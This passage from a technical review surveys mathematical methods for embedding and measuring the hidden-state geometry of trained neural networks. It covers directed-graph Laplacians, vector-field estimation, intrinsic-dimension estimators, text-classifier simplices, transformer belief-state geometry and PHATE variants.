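compared with 9 on the undirected ring. But reversing every transition gives 10.08 again. Distances can reveal that the ring has a direction, but not which direction. A method has to record that somewhere else, for example as a complex phase or as an arrow at each state.

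### Weighting by time spent

The directed Laplacian, which Fan Chung introduced in 2005, is a more careful way to symmetrise. Seabrook and Wiskott write it as

L = I − ½ (Π^(1/2) P Π^(−1/2) + Π^(−1/2) Pᵀ Π^(1/2))

where Π is a diagonal matrix of the long-run shares of time π(i). It amounts to replacing each p(i, j) with

½ [p(i, j) + π(j) p(j, i) / π(i)]

which is the average of the walk and the same walk run backwards in time. The result has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, and it leaves π unchanged.

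Suppose a network cycles from A to B to C and back to A, always leaving A and C on the next step but leaving B with a probability of only 0.1 per step. It spends 83 per cent of its time at B. Averaging P with its transpose reduces that share to 48 per cent, whereas Chung's version leaves it at 83 per cent. Neither method preserves the direction of the cycle. On the directed ring, where every group has the same π, the two methods agree, and Chung's Laplacian gives the undirected ring.

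It also requires every π(i) to be positive. In the three-stage trial, a long walk ends up in C and stays there, so π is zero at A and B. The usual remedy is to add a small chance of jumping to a random state at every step. The network makes no such jumps, however, and the result depends on the chance chosen. Raising it from 5 to 15 per cent lowers the share of time spent in C from 91 to 76 per cent. Linking the end of each trial to the start of another also lets the walk return to A and B, but it adds a loop to the data that may not exist in the network.

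### Direction as a phase

Fanuel, Alaíz and colleagues (2016), in *Magnetic Eigenmaps for the Visualization of Directed Networks*, keep the direction by making the matrix complex. They give each pair of states u and v the average weight w(u, v) of its two directions, and set

L(u, v) = −w(u, v) e^(−2πig) if the link runs from u to v
L(u, v) = −w(u, v) e^(2πig) if the link runs from v to u

A two-way link has no exponential factor, and the diagonal holds each state's total weight. The researcher chooses g, called the charge. Swapping u and v turns each entry into its complex conjugate, so the eigenvalues are real and the eigenvectors are perpendicular. The eigenvectors are complex, and their phases serve as coordinates.

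To apply this to the directed ring, keep only the more common direction of each link and ignore the steps that stay put. After normalisation, the eigenvalue for e^(ikθ) is

1 − cos(30k° − 360g°)

With g = 1/12, the smallest eigenvalue belongs to k = 1, and the phase of its eigenvector is θ, which increases in the direction the network moves. Reversing the links selects k = −1, so the phase increases in the opposite direction.

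The choice of g determines which eigenvector is selected. On this ring, any value between 1/24 and 1/8 selects k = 1. A smaller value selects the constant eigenvector, which has no direction, and g = 1/4 selects k = 3, which gives the same phase to groups 120 degrees apart. Choosing g well requires knowing roughly how many groups make up a lap. Fanuel and colleagues suggest 1/3 for cycles of three links and 1/4 for cycles of four, but say there is no established method for choosing g.

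The magnetic Laplacian also suits a one-way sequence without loops. If each link raises a quantity h by one, such as the number of stages completed in a trial, the eigenvalues are those of the undirected graph, and the phase of the first eigenvector is 2πgh, which repeats every 1/g stages. However, links that record only direction do not capture speed, so a ring with probabilities of 0.4 forward and 0.1 back gets the same coordinates as one with 0.26 and 0.24.

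### Arrows on an undirected map

Another approach is to accept the positions from a symmetric map and estimate an arrow at each one. Perrault-Joncas and Meilă (2014), in *Estimating Vector Fields on Manifolds and the Embedding of Directed Graphs*, assume that the similarity from x to y has the form

k(x, y) = h(x, y) [1 + ½ r(x, y) · (y − x)]

where h is a symmetric kernel and r is a vector field that favours moves in one direction. Their algorithm estimates the manifold, the density of the states and the vector field together. It first averages the similarities with their transpose and computes an ordinary diffusion map with α = 1, which supplies the coordinates and the density. It then normalises the original, one-way similarities in the same way. Applying both transition matrices to the coordinates and subtracting gives the arrows, up to a constant factor.

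On the directed ring, the one-way matrix multiplies e^(iθ) by 0.933 + 0.15i and the symmetric matrix multiplies it by 0.933. The difference, 0.15i e^(iθ), corresponds to the arrow

0.15 (−sin θ, cos θ)

which points forward along the circle. At that speed a lap takes about 42 steps. A clock running backwards has its arrows reversed, and a ring that only stores an angle has none, so this method separates all three.

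It cannot recover the overall scale of r or the part of r that points off the manifold. In simulations on part of a sphere, the recovered arrows closely matched the true ones with as few as 500 points. Perrault-Joncas and Meilă also analysed 7,816 careers by counting moves among 213 jobs, much as one could count moves among groups of hidden states. In that analysis, they distinguish r from the total flow, which also includes drift caused by uneven density. A researcher who wants to know where the network goes next needs the total flow.

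Michaelides, Hillston and Sanguinetti (2019), in *Geometric fluid approximation for general continuous-time Markov chains*, turn such arrows into a differential equation. They take coordinates y from a diffusion map, compute the average movement at each state,

β(i) = Σ_j q(i, j) (y_j − y_i)

where q(i, j) is the rate of moving from i to j, and fit a smooth vector field through the results. The equation approximates the average position of many runs, which can differ greatly from any single run. On the directed ring, β has an inward part of 0.067 as well as the forward part of 0.15, because walkers spread around the ring and their average moves towards the centre. Following the arrows for 40 steps would shrink the circle to about 7 per cent of its radius. A researcher who took this for the path of one trial would report a stable fixed point in the middle of the ring, where the network never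 goes.

Debaussart-Joniec, Blanchard and Kalogeratos (2026), in *A Finslerian Approach for Embedding Directed Data*, start from distances that depend on the direction of travel. In the version they estimate, a short move v has length

F(v) = √(vᵀ A v) + b · v

where the matrix A describes the undirected geometry and the vector b, whose length must be below 1, makes some directions cheaper than others. They prove that as the sample grows and the bandwidth shrinks at a suitable rate, the symmetric part of the kernel gives a diffusion operator, and the antisymmetric part gives the derivative along a vector field. On a Swiss roll with 1,000 to 4,000 points, the typical recovered arrow pointed almost exactly the right way, and the error in the squared strength of the asymmetry was between 7 and 17 per cent.

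Strong drift makes F harder to estimate. When b had length 0.9, so that distances against the drift were 19 times as long as distances with it, only about half the points yielded a valid estimate. A network that never moves backwards on its limit cycle is an even more extreme case. The theory also assumes independent samples and known one-way distances, and a set of trajectories does not directly provide either.

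Dagès and colleagues use a simpler space in which b is the same everywhere, following *Finsler Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025). The distance from x to y is ‖y − x‖ + b · (y − x). This works for progress from the start of a trial to its end, but not for a clock, because the moves around any closed loop add up to zero. The b terms therefore cancel, and a lap has the same length in either direction.

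### A kernel that looks ahead

MacDonald, Bhaskar and colleagues (2023), in *A Flow Artist for High-Dimensional Cellular Data*, use velocities to decide which states count as neighbours. Their "flashlight" kernel is

k(i, j) = exp(−[‖x_i − x_j‖² + β(‖v_i‖ − v_i · u_ij)] / σ)

where v_i is the velocity at state i and u_ij is a vector of length one pointing from i to j. A trained network supplies the velocity for free, as h(t+1) − h(t). With ‖v_i‖ = 1 and β = σ, a neighbour straight ahead keeps its full Gaussian similarity, one to the side keeps 37 per cent and one directly behind keeps 14 per cent. MacDonald and colleagues describe backward motion as impossible under this kernel, but the formula only makes it unlikely unless β is large.

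They then divide by the row sums and average the result with its transpose to get real eigenvectors. A diffusion map of the averaged matrix provides target distances for a small neural network that places the points. A second network learns arrows that lead from each point to its neighbours ahead. On a ring with uniform flow, the target distances would again be the same for either direction, so only the arrows can show which way the states move.

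The arrows helped most in a test with two intertwined spirals whose points moved in opposite directions. At the highest noise level, the spirals overlapped in every embedding, but their opposing arrows still distinguished them. A trained network's trajectories can also cross the same region in opposite directions, but only if their inputs or noise differ, because the hidden state, input and noise together determine the next state. The other tests used toy shapes and simulated cells, so it is unknown how well the method works on hidden states.

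### Distances from hitting probabilities

Boyd, Fraiman and colleagues (2020), in *A Metric on Directed Graphs and Markov Chains Based on Hitting Probabilities*, build a true distance from a one-way walk without first making the walk symmetric. Let Q(i, j) be the probability that a walker starting at i reaches j before returning to i, where staying at i for a step counts as a return. Boyd and colleagues prove that

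π(i) Q(i, j) = π(j) Q(j, i)

even when the walk itself is not reversible. One version of their distance is

d(i, j) = −log √(Q(i, j) Q(j, i))

On the directed ring, Q is 0.40 for adjacent groups and 0.30 for opposite ones, so the distances are 0.92 and 1.20. On the undirected ring, the distances are 1.30 and 2.48. The distances therefore distinguish the clock from the ring that stores an angle, but they are the same for clocks running in opposite directions.

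These distances are less useful for reading position. Groups three places apart on the directed ring are 1.19 apart, almost as far as opposite groups, because a walker that gets away from its starting point will probably go all the way round. Doubling the number of groups would hardly change the distance between opposite ones. If the walker always steps forward, it is certain to reach every other group before returning, so all the distances are zero and the ring collapses to a point. Boyd and colleagues describe other versions of the distance that prevent this collapse, but on a one-way ring those versions make every pair of groups equally far apart.

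### Keeping both sets of eigenvectors

A researcher can also work with the complex eigenvectors directly. A matrix that is not symmetric has separate right and left eigenvectors. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Asymmetry in Spectral Graph Theory*, puts the right ones in the columns of a matrix V and the left ones in the rows of V⁻¹, so that

P^t = V Λ^t V⁻¹

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Each left eigenvector is perpendicular to every right eigenvector except its own partner, which replaces the ordinary perpendicularity of a symmetric problem. Nothing is averaged away. On the directed ring, the phase of the first nonconstant eigenvector gives the position, and its eigenvalue gives the direction, the lap time of 39 steps and the rate at which walkers spread.

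This approach is sensitive to error. In the three-stage trial, one eigenvector is missing, so V⁻¹ does not exist. If the probability of staying in B is 0.51 instead of 0.5, the set of eigenvectors is complete, but two of them are only about 1 degree apart, so inverting V magnifies some errors about 50 times.

Gokavarapu measures this sensitivity by the condition number of V, which is 1 when the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length one. The condition number was 1 for a one-way cycle and rose to 28 when a strong shortcut was added across it. The error in reconstructing a signal from a subset of states rose 3.6-fold. Gokavarapu concludes that nearly parallel eigenvectors, not asymmetry alone, cause instability. But the one-way cycle's error was already 2.3 times that of an undirected cycle, and the comparison used a single example of each graph.

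### Direction supplied by the input

Even a method that preserves direction perfectly cannot show whether the direction comes from the network or from its input. Suppose the simulated animal in the heading task turns left four times as often as right. The network's stored angle can then move around the ring with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, like the clock. The complex eigenvalue and the arrows will also match the clock's, although this network would hold its angle still if the animal stopped turning.

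With a trained network, the researcher can set the turning input to zero and count the transitions again. Only a limit cycle would then keep circulating. An experimenter recording from an animal cannot easily remove the input, but can compute separate arrows for periods of left and right turning. Arrows that reverse with the turns suggest that the circuit is following its input.

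## Tests on networks whose task variables are known

Some tasks are simple enough that a researcher can list in advance the variables the hidden state must encode. An algorithm run on such a network should recover one coordinate for each of those variables. Fadanni and colleagues ran this check on the twenty tasks mentioned earlier. They trained ten networks on each task, ran every network for 200 trials and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the states it visited. The stimuli in all the tasks are directions on a circle, and the network responds by pointing in a direction or by holding still.

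### Four ways to estimate the dimension

Parallel analysis is a version of PCA. The researcher shuffles each unit's activity independently across the saved states, which destroys the correlations between units. The researcher then counts the principal components of the real data that have more variance than shuffled data would produce. Like other linear counts, this overestimates the dimension of a curved manifold.

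Two-NN and the maximum-likelihood estimator estimate dimension from distances to near neighbours. On an evenly sampled manifold of dimension D, the number of states within a distance r of a state grows as r^D, so the second-nearest neighbour is more than x times as far away as the nearest with probability x^(−D). Two-NN estimates D by fitting this distribution to the measured ratios. The ratio exceeds 2 for a quarter of the states in two dimensions and for fewer than one in a hundred in seven. The maximum-likelihood estimator uses the same relationship between distance and dimension, but with more neighbours. Noise affects Two-NN in particular, because small errors in 256 units make the distances to the two nearest neighbours almost equal, as they would be on a manifold of many dimensions.

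Fadanni and colleagues propose a fourth estimator, which extends a method by Erba and colleagues. In the original method, the researcher subtracts the mean from every state and rescales each one to length one, so that the states lie on a sphere. If the cloud extends equally in D directions, the squared distance between two rescaled states averages 2, with a standard deviation of 2/√D, which is 1.41 for two dimensions, 0.63 for ten and 0.2 for a hundred. The researcher then measures the share of pairs closer than each distance r and chooses the D whose theoretical curve fits best. Because the method uses pairs at all distances, it needs few samples, and about 20 points can be enough to identify a dimension of 200.

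On a curved surface, however, this method partly counts the directions into which the surface bends. It gives 2.73 for a Swiss roll. Fadanni and colleagues therefore apply it locally. They pick 100 states at random, take the K nearest neighbours of each for a range of K, and estimate D separately in every neighbourhood. To detect bending, they compute

δ = (distance from the neighbourhood's centre of mass to its closest state) / (average nearest-neighbour distance)

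In a flat patch, the centre of mass lies among the states, and δ is about 1. For 100 states spaced evenly around a whole ring, the centre is one radius away from every state, and δ is about 16. Fadanni and colleagues discard neighbourhoods with δ above 2 and those where the theoretical curve fits comparatively badly. They then report the peak of the histogram of the remaining estimates. On the Swiss roll, a neighbourhood of 500 points had a δ of 0.9 and gave an estimated dimension of 2.04, while one of 4,000 points had a δ of about 15 and gave 2.65.

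### A disc of time and angle

The React-Go task produces the cone of trajectories described earlier. Two coordinates should be enough to describe it, the time within the trial and the angle of the response. The local estimator gave a dimension of 2.35 and parallel analysis gave 7. Maximum likelihood gave the 3.34 mentioned earlier, and Two-NN gave the 7.03 that fell to 2.05 after thinning. The middle 80 per cent of the local estimates ran from 2.09 to 3.89, so even here the expected value of 2 fell slightly outside the range.

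Fadanni and colleagues then ran locally linear embedding with two output coordinates, which produced a disc. Distance from the centre matched the time within the trial, and the angle around the disc matched the response. This is encouraging because PCA had spread the same cone over several components, with 64 per cent of the variance in the first and between 5 and 10 per cent in each of the next four. But this is one result from one task. Fadanni and colleagues call it a cursory example and do not quantify how closely the coordinates match the variables.

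The dimension of two is also weak evidence of what the network learned. If trials differ only in the direction of the stimulus, the bound proved by Pellegrino and Chadwick limits any noiseless network, trained or not, to two dimensions, one for the direction and one for elapsed time. Fadanni and colleagues compare trained networks with one another, not with untrained ones, so React-Go tests the estimator well but provides little evidence of whether training shaped the manifold.

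The twenty tasks include Go tasks, in which the network responds towards or directly away from one stimulus; decision tasks, in which it picks the stronger of two stimuli; and matching tasks, in which it reports whether two successive stimuli match.

| Task family | Expected dimension | Parallel analysis | Maximum likelihood | Two-NN | Local estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | about 2 | 6.43 | 3.09 | 7.42 | 2.41 |
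| Decision | about 3 | 7.08 | 2.23 | 5.26 | 3.16 |
| Matching | about 3 | 3.40 | 4.14 | 6.63 | 2.45 |

The local estimator was closest to the expected value for the Go and decision tasks, and it varied less across trained networks. For the Go tasks it stayed between 2.2 and 2.6, whereas parallel analysis ranged from 3 to 11, depending on the task and the training run. This supports the idea that the intrinsic dimension reflects the task, while the linear dimension depends more on how a particular network solves it.

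The expected values are less certain than they appear in the table. Fadanni and colleagues derive the 2 for Go tasks from what the network has to encode, but they explain the third dimension in decision tasks by looking at the trajectories. Trajectories that end in the same response form a loose bundle instead of a single curve, partly because the state takes a different route back to rest after the stimuli disappear. The agreement between 3.16 and "about 3" is therefore weaker evidence than the agreement between 2.41 and "about 2".

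Comparing two kinds of decision task is more informative. When both stimuli appeared together, most networks gave estimates between 2 and 3. When the network had to remember the first stimulus until the second appeared, most gave 3.5 to 4. With the same estimator and the same kind of network, the estimate rose by about one dimension when the task added one thing to remember. Yet the matching tasks also require memory of a first stimulus, and their estimates stayed near 2.5. One possible reason is that the estimator returns the most common local dimension. If a network needs extra dimensions only during a brief comparison, the more numerous states from the rest of the trial can determine the estimate.

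### Data with a dimension fixed in advance

Simulated recordings provide a stricter test because the right answer is known. Altan and colleagues built a set from the firing rates of neurons in monkey motor cortex. They drew d independent signals from the recorded rates, smoothed them in time and mixed them with random weights into 96 simulated channels. In a second version, an exponential function bends the surface the data lie on without changing d.

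On the unbent data, Fadanni and colleagues' estimator gave 8.8, 16.7 and 29.3 for true dimensions of 10, 20 and 40. Two-NN gave 8.8, 10.4 and 6.5, so its estimate was lower for 40 dimensions than for 10. The local estimator's values were too low because many dimensions had so little variance that they were almost impossible to tell from noise. When Fadanni and colleagues gave all the signals equal variance, the estimates were close to the true dimensions. In a trained network, the estimator could likewise miss a variable that barely changes the hidden state.

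The ranges given with these estimates can mislead, because they describe how much the estimates vary between neighbourhoods, and all the estimates can err in the same direction. In all five unbent data sets, the true dimension was above the 90th percentile of the local estimates. For a true dimension of 3, for instance, the range was 2.62 to 2.96.

Bending the data made the dimension harder to estimate. For d = 20, Fadanni and colleagues give an estimate of 20.7 in their text and 16.2 in their summary table. For d = 40, both figures are about 17. The bent data have a dense core and a sparse periphery, where small neighbourhoods contain too few points to extend in all 40 directions. Including the poorly fitted neighbourhoods, which are normally excluded, raised the estimate to 48.7. This is much closer to 40, but a researcher who did not already know the true dimension would have little reason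 to include them.

An estimator that always returned small numbers would do well on simple tasks, so it matters that this one can return large ones. Fadanni and colleagues applied it to published recordings of about 10,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. For 2,800 different photographs, it estimated 215 and 189 dimensions in two recordings, and no neighbourhood showed appreciable curvature. For striped patterns drifting in 32 directions, it estimated about 12 dimensions. Direction is a single angle, which on its own would trace out a one-dimensional ring, so most of those dimensions must have another source. Noise, the mouse's running and the gaps between the 32 directions could all contribute, so knowing the one variable that the experimenter controls is not enough to predict the dimension of the brain's activity.

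### Counting dimensions in text classifiers

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, trained recurrent networks to sort text into N classes. They began with a toy language with one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. A phrase belongs to the class whose evidence word occurs most often. For three classes, the network's activity formed a flat triangle. They had at first expected it to fill N dimensions, a cube in this case, because a network could solve the task by keeping N running counts.

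This is because only the differences between the counts matter. Adding one to every count changes no decision, so the network can subtract the average count without affecting its decisions. With three classes, a word for the first class then moves the state by (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and words for the second and third classes move it by (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3). These three moves lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and making each of them once returns the state to where it started. With N classes, subtracting the average leaves N − 1 independent numbers, and the states fill a simplex, which generalizes the triangle and the tetrahedron to any number of dimensions.

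For three classes, two dimensions held more than 97 per cent of the variance. Aitken and colleagues then trained networks on up to ten classes, and N − 1 dimensions held more than 95 per cent each time, where N is the number of classes. Networks trained on real news articles formed a rough triangle for three classes and a rough tetrahedron for four. The first result was unexpected, but the revised rule predicted the later ones.

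The rule changes with the structure of the task. For five-star reviews, which have five classes, the hidden states lay close to a plane rather than in four dimensions. Position in the plane roughly tracked how positive a review was and how strongly worded. When a text could carry two emotion labels at once, the states of networks trained on a toy version of the task filled a square, because the network has to make two separate yes-or-no decisions and must also track the total amount of evidence. Aitken and colleagues could predict such differences from the training data alone. They counted how often each word occurs in each class and measured how many dimensions the table of counts needs, which is two for five-star reviews.

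Aitken and colleagues tried five measures of dimension, including maximum likelihood and a local version of the participation ratio. They kept the 95 per cent variance threshold and the ordinary participation ratio because those two best matched the theoretical prediction of N − 1, so the match is not independent support for that prediction. Other findings, such as the alignment of the triangle's corners with the rows of the readout matrix, don't depend on this choice. The number of dimensions also depends on training, since a stronger penalty on large weights can flatten the simplex into fewer dimensions.

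*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* tested the rule on short requests to a voice assistant, such as asking for the weather or rating a book. With seven balanced intents, the rule predicts six dimensions. Among networks with 20 recurrent units, simple recurrent networks and gated recurrent unit networks needed four principal components to reach 95 per cent of the variance, and LSTMs needed five. The count also varied with the number of units and the length of the word vectors. The study concludes that recurrent networks can encode the task in fewer dimensions than the rule predicts.

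That is possible because two dimensions are enough to tell seven classes apart. If the final states for the seven intents are equally spaced around a unit circle, and each unit readout vector points at its own intent, the inner product is 1 for the right intent and at most 0.62 for any other. The network needs N − 1 dimensions for N classes, or six here, only if it keeps a separate graded score for every class.

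However, this result does not show that the networks were that efficient, because what the study calls the intrinsic dimension is a linear count with a threshold. If six directions held 40, 25, 18, 12, 3 and 2 per cent of the variance, the count would be four, even if the network tracked all six. The count could also be four if the activity lay on a curved manifold with fewer intrinsic dimensions. An estimator that handles curvature would help with the curved manifold but, as the simulated recordings showed, not much with the low-variance directions.

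The hidden states also fell short of N − 1 dimensions on a second data set, but here this was partly because the network failed to learn the task. The data set contains requests about air travel, nearly 74 per cent of which have the same intent. For the 16 intents that the study could analyse, the hidden states needed nine components instead of 15. The rare intents mostly merged into one region. The network never correctly identified a request about meals, for which it had seen only six training examples.

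### Networks trained only to predict

In the tasks so far, training rewards the network for reporting the variable that the researcher later looks for, so we should expect the hidden states to contain it. A network trained only to predict its next observation is not rewarded for reporting such a variable, so it is more interesting if its states line up with one it does not observe, such as the position of a simulated animal.

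*Representation Learning in Partially Observable Environments using Sensorimotor Prediction* (2018) is an early example. A simulated agent explored rooms with five laser distance sensors, and recurrent networks learned to predict the next readings. In the simplest room, the prediction error on new data was 0.0024 for a network that also received the agent's movements and 0.036 for one that did not. The study plotted the ten-dimensional internal states on two principal components and coloured each point by the shortest laser reading. In networks without movement information, states in which the lasers detected nothing lay next to states in which the agent was almost touching a wall. The study treats these plots as hints about what the networks learned.

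*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) gives a clearer match, but in an encoder that turns images into vectors of 64 numbers, not in the state that a recurrent network carries from step to step. The encoder learned from images and actions in a two-dimensional world, without receiving the true positions. Two principal components carried nearly all the variance, and a square grid of positions in the world became a nearly square grid in the plane of those components, so PCA was enough here.

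Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction*, work out when accurate prediction guarantees this kind of recovery. They define the state of a system as its complete list of responses to every measurement in a chosen set. An encoder turns some of those measurements into a learned state, from which a predictor estimates a set P of target measurements. Let L be the largest prediction error. If the encoder gives two different states the same code, the predictor must return the same answer for both. That answer is within L of each state's true target values, so the targets of the two states differ by at most 2L. Now let ω_P(r) be the largest overall difference between any two states whose targets differ by at most r. The error R of the best possible reconstruction of the state then satisfies

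R ≤ ω_P(2L)

What a network must learn to predict well depends on its targets. If an animal moves in two dimensions but all the target measurements depend only on how far east it is, a network can predict perfectly without representing how far north it is. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the targets distinguish every pair of states, prediction error and reconstruction error go to zero together. If the encoder is also continuous and the set of states is closed and bounded, the learned states then have the same topology as the true ones, so a ring stays a ring, though it may be stretched or bent in any way.

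Keeping the guarantee equally tight takes many more targets as the dimension grows. With m well-chosen targets, the part of the reconstruction error that better prediction cannot remove is at most proportional to m^(−1/(2d)), where d is roughly the dimension of the set of states. Halving that bound takes 4 times as many targets in one dimension and 16 times as many in two. L is also the worst error over all possible states, whereas training usually minimises an average, so a network with a low average error could still confuse states that it rarely visits.

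### Shapes derived before looking

For some prediction tasks, a researcher can calculate the exact arrangement of states that an ideal predictor would need, down to the distances between them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generate training sequences with a hidden Markov model, a simple machine that moves at random among a few internal conditions and emits a symbol at each move. The machine's conditions are called hidden states too, so "source state" is a safer name for them here. The predictor sees only the symbols. The best it can do is maintain a belief, a list η of the probabilities that the source is in each of its states. After a symbol x, the belief becomes

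η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1)

where entry (i, j) of the matrix T(x) is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j, and 1 is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities sum to one.

For example, a source might repeat a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random digit, in that order. A predictor's belief is the probabilities that the next symbol will be the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit. Before seeing any symbols, its belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If it then sees a 0, that was the fixed 0 with probability 2/3 and the random digit with probability 1/3, so the belief becomes (1/3, 2/3, 0). If a 1 follows, it must have been the fixed 1, and the belief becomes (0, 0, 1). A predictor that sees the 1 before the 0 ends up at (1/2, 1/2, 0) instead.

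After either sequence, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and is 0 only a quarter of the time in the second. A predictor that merged the two beliefs would predict the next symbol just as well but make worse predictions one step later. A recurrent network's hidden state is its only record of the past, so it must represent the two beliefs differently to predict as well as possible at every step.

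Each belief over three source states is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) defines the belief-state geometry as the set of all beliefs that some finite sequence of symbols can produce. For Mess3, a source with three states and three symbols, this set is a fractal. Nothing in the symbol sequences resembles this fractal, which makes it a demanding prediction.

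Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, a network without recurrence, on sequences from Mess3. They then used linear regression to map its 64-dimensional activity to the true beliefs. The mapped activity formed the fractal, and the fit improved during training. Regression can produce a target shape from unrelated data, so they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence and fitted the map again. All the points then collapsed to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the sequences, it reproduced the fractal on the other 80 per cent.

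They also tested whether the activity represented more than the probabilities of the next symbol. They used a source with 36 possible beliefs about its state, many of which imply the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-symbol probabilities with an R² of only 0.31.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) extended the test to recurrent networks in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They trained LSTMs as well as transformers on Mess3 and two other sources. No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate the second source, but a model with a single quantum bit can, and that model's beliefs fill part of a flat disc. The third source needs an even more general kind of model. For all three, a linear map from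 the LSTM's activity reproduced the predicted shape of the beliefs. The networks are ordinary software, and the quantum mathematics only describes the most compact set of beliefs.

The comparisons in this study address the problem that React-Go left open. An untrained recurrent network also carries traces of recent symbols, and a regression might combine them into roughly the right shape. Riechers and colleagues therefore repeated the fit on networks with random weights. The error was high, so training, and not just the input, must have arranged the states in the trained networks. The researchers also fitted the best finite model that remembers only the last three symbols, and concluded that trained networks follow the full beliefs instead.

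They also claim that networks represent belief geometry whenever they learn to predict well, and *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) likewise calls the geometry universal across recurrent networks and transformers. Three small sources are weak evidence for a universal claim. The argument from optimal prediction shows that the information must be present, but not that it must be arranged linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves one of their tasks perfectly without a linear arrangement. The linear arrangement found in trained networks is therefore an empirical result, and it might not hold for larger problems. Their sources had three to five states, and they expect that for board games or natural language the beliefs would have more dimensions than the network and nobody could calculate them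 exactly.

Belief-state tests also provide little evidence about diffusion maps and related methods. The linear fit uses the true beliefs as its target, so it is a decoder rather than an embedding. The research organisation Simplex reports that ordinary PCA, which uses no such labels, showed shapes that Simplex had derived in advance for the layers of a transformer, but the LSTM results depend on the labelled fit. A fractal would also be difficult for nonlinear methods. Locally linear embedding and the local dimension estimator assume that a small enough patch of the manifold is nearly flat and evenly filled, but a fractal has gaps at every scale.

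### Choosing the colours

An embedding gives coordinates but doesn't identify the variables they represent. The researchers identified the variables in the React-Go disc by colouring its points by time and by response angle. Colouring the points by stimulus angle instead of response angle would have produced the same picture, because the stimulus and the response always share a direction in that task. The version in which the network points away from the stimulus has the same problem, since the two angles always differ by 180 degrees. The disc therefore cannot show whether the network is storing the stimulus direction or has already prepared its response. A task in which the same stimulus sometimes requires different responses could distinguish the two.

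A match with a known variable shows that the hidden states vary in an orderly way with that variable and that the algorithm preserved the order. Another variable might have matched better, or the network might carry other variables too weakly for the algorithm to detect. A match also does not show that the network uses the variable.

A match is stronger evidence if it could easily have failed. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes a sound order of work, in which the researcher specifies the process, computes the geometry and its dimension exactly, and only then checks whether they appear in the network. The Mess3 test could have failed, since the fractal did not appear in shuffled data or in untrained networks. An expected dimension of "about 3", or a measure chosen because it agrees with the theory, makes a test much harder to fail. A researcher can make any of these tests stricter by fixing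 the neighbourhood size and the number of coordinates in advance, colouring the same plot by rival variables, and repeating the analysis on untrained networks.

Few studies have tested nonlinear embeddings on trained recurrent networks with known variables. Aitken and colleagues and the intent study used PCA, the belief-state studies used linear regression, and only Fadanni and colleagues used a nonlinear embedding. None of these studies used a diffusion map. Besides React-Go, Fadanni and colleagues report results for a task in which the network must choose between two stimuli while ignoring two others. The local estimator gave 3.26 dimensions for this task, and locally linear embedding could only approximately flatten the states onto a two-dimensional surface.

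## Exploratory studies of networks in training and of hippocampal recordings

Researchers often compute an embedding without knowing which variables it should contain. They colour the points by whatever quantities they have recorded and look for an orderly pattern. Any pattern they find needs a separate test, because a researcher who tries enough plots will find a pattern in one of them.

### PHATE compares ratios of probabilities

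PHATE, which Moon and colleagues developed in 2019 for biological data, begins much like a diffusion map. It gives each point its own bandwidth, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, averages the resulting similarities in both directions and turns them into a random walk. It then compares the logarithms of the walkers' probabilities after t hops:

dist(i, j)² = Σ_u [log p_t(i, u) − log p_t(j, u)]²

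Multidimensional scaling turns these distances into two or three coordinates.

The logarithm helps with distant points. Diffusion distance stops growing once two walkers no longer reach the same places. Suppose the points lie evenly along a line, and the destinations of each walker follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Diffusion distance is then 99 per cent of its maximum for points 4s apart and practically 100 per cent for points 8s apart. For the logarithms, however,

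log p_t(i, u) − log p_t(j, u) = (x_i − x_j)(u − c) / s²

where x_i and x_j are the positions of the two points and c is their midpoint. For pairs with the same midpoint, PHATE's distance is exactly proportional to their separation, so 8s comes out twice as far as 4s.

Taking logarithms has a drawback, because it makes rare destinations count as much as common ones. The difference between probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 contributes as much as the difference between 0.1 and 0.01, although the smaller probabilities may depend on a few doubtful links. Zero has no logarithm, so the walk must be long enough to reach every point, or the software must add a small constant.

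### Embedding units instead of states

*Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) extended PHATE to recurrent networks in training. The method, MM-PHATE, builds on an earlier version by Gigante and colleagues for networks without recurrence. Each point in an MM-PHATE plot is one hidden unit at one time step in one epoch (a full pass through the training data). The point's original coordinates are the unit's activity on each sample trial.

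Each MM-PHATE point represents one unit's activity across trials, whereas the methods described earlier embed hidden states, which contain the activity of all units on one trial. With 20 units and 100 trials, an MM-PHATE point has 100 numbers and a hidden state has 20. The two kinds of embedding can look completely different. Suppose a network has two units whose activities are cos θ and sin θ, where θ varies evenly across trials. Its hidden states form a ring, but MM-PHATE has only two points at each time step. A loop in an MM-PHATE plot therefore doesn't show the shape of the hidden-state manifold.

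MM-PHATE first standardises each unit's activity, separately at every time step and epoch, so that it has mean zero and variance one across trials. If T and T′ are the standardised activities of two points, their similarity is

exp(−(‖T − T′‖/σ)^α) for two units at the same time step and epoch
exp(−‖T − T′‖²/ε²) for one unit at two different time steps or epochs
0 for any other pair

Here σ is the distance from a unit to its fifth nearest neighbour at that moment, ε is a fixed bandwidth and α sets how sharply similarity falls with distance. Xie and colleagues average this matrix with its transpose and run PHATE on the result. In one step, a random walker can move to another unit at the same moment or follow the same unit through time and training, but not both. This favours embeddings in which each unit traces a continuous path.

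### Tests on simulated bifurcations

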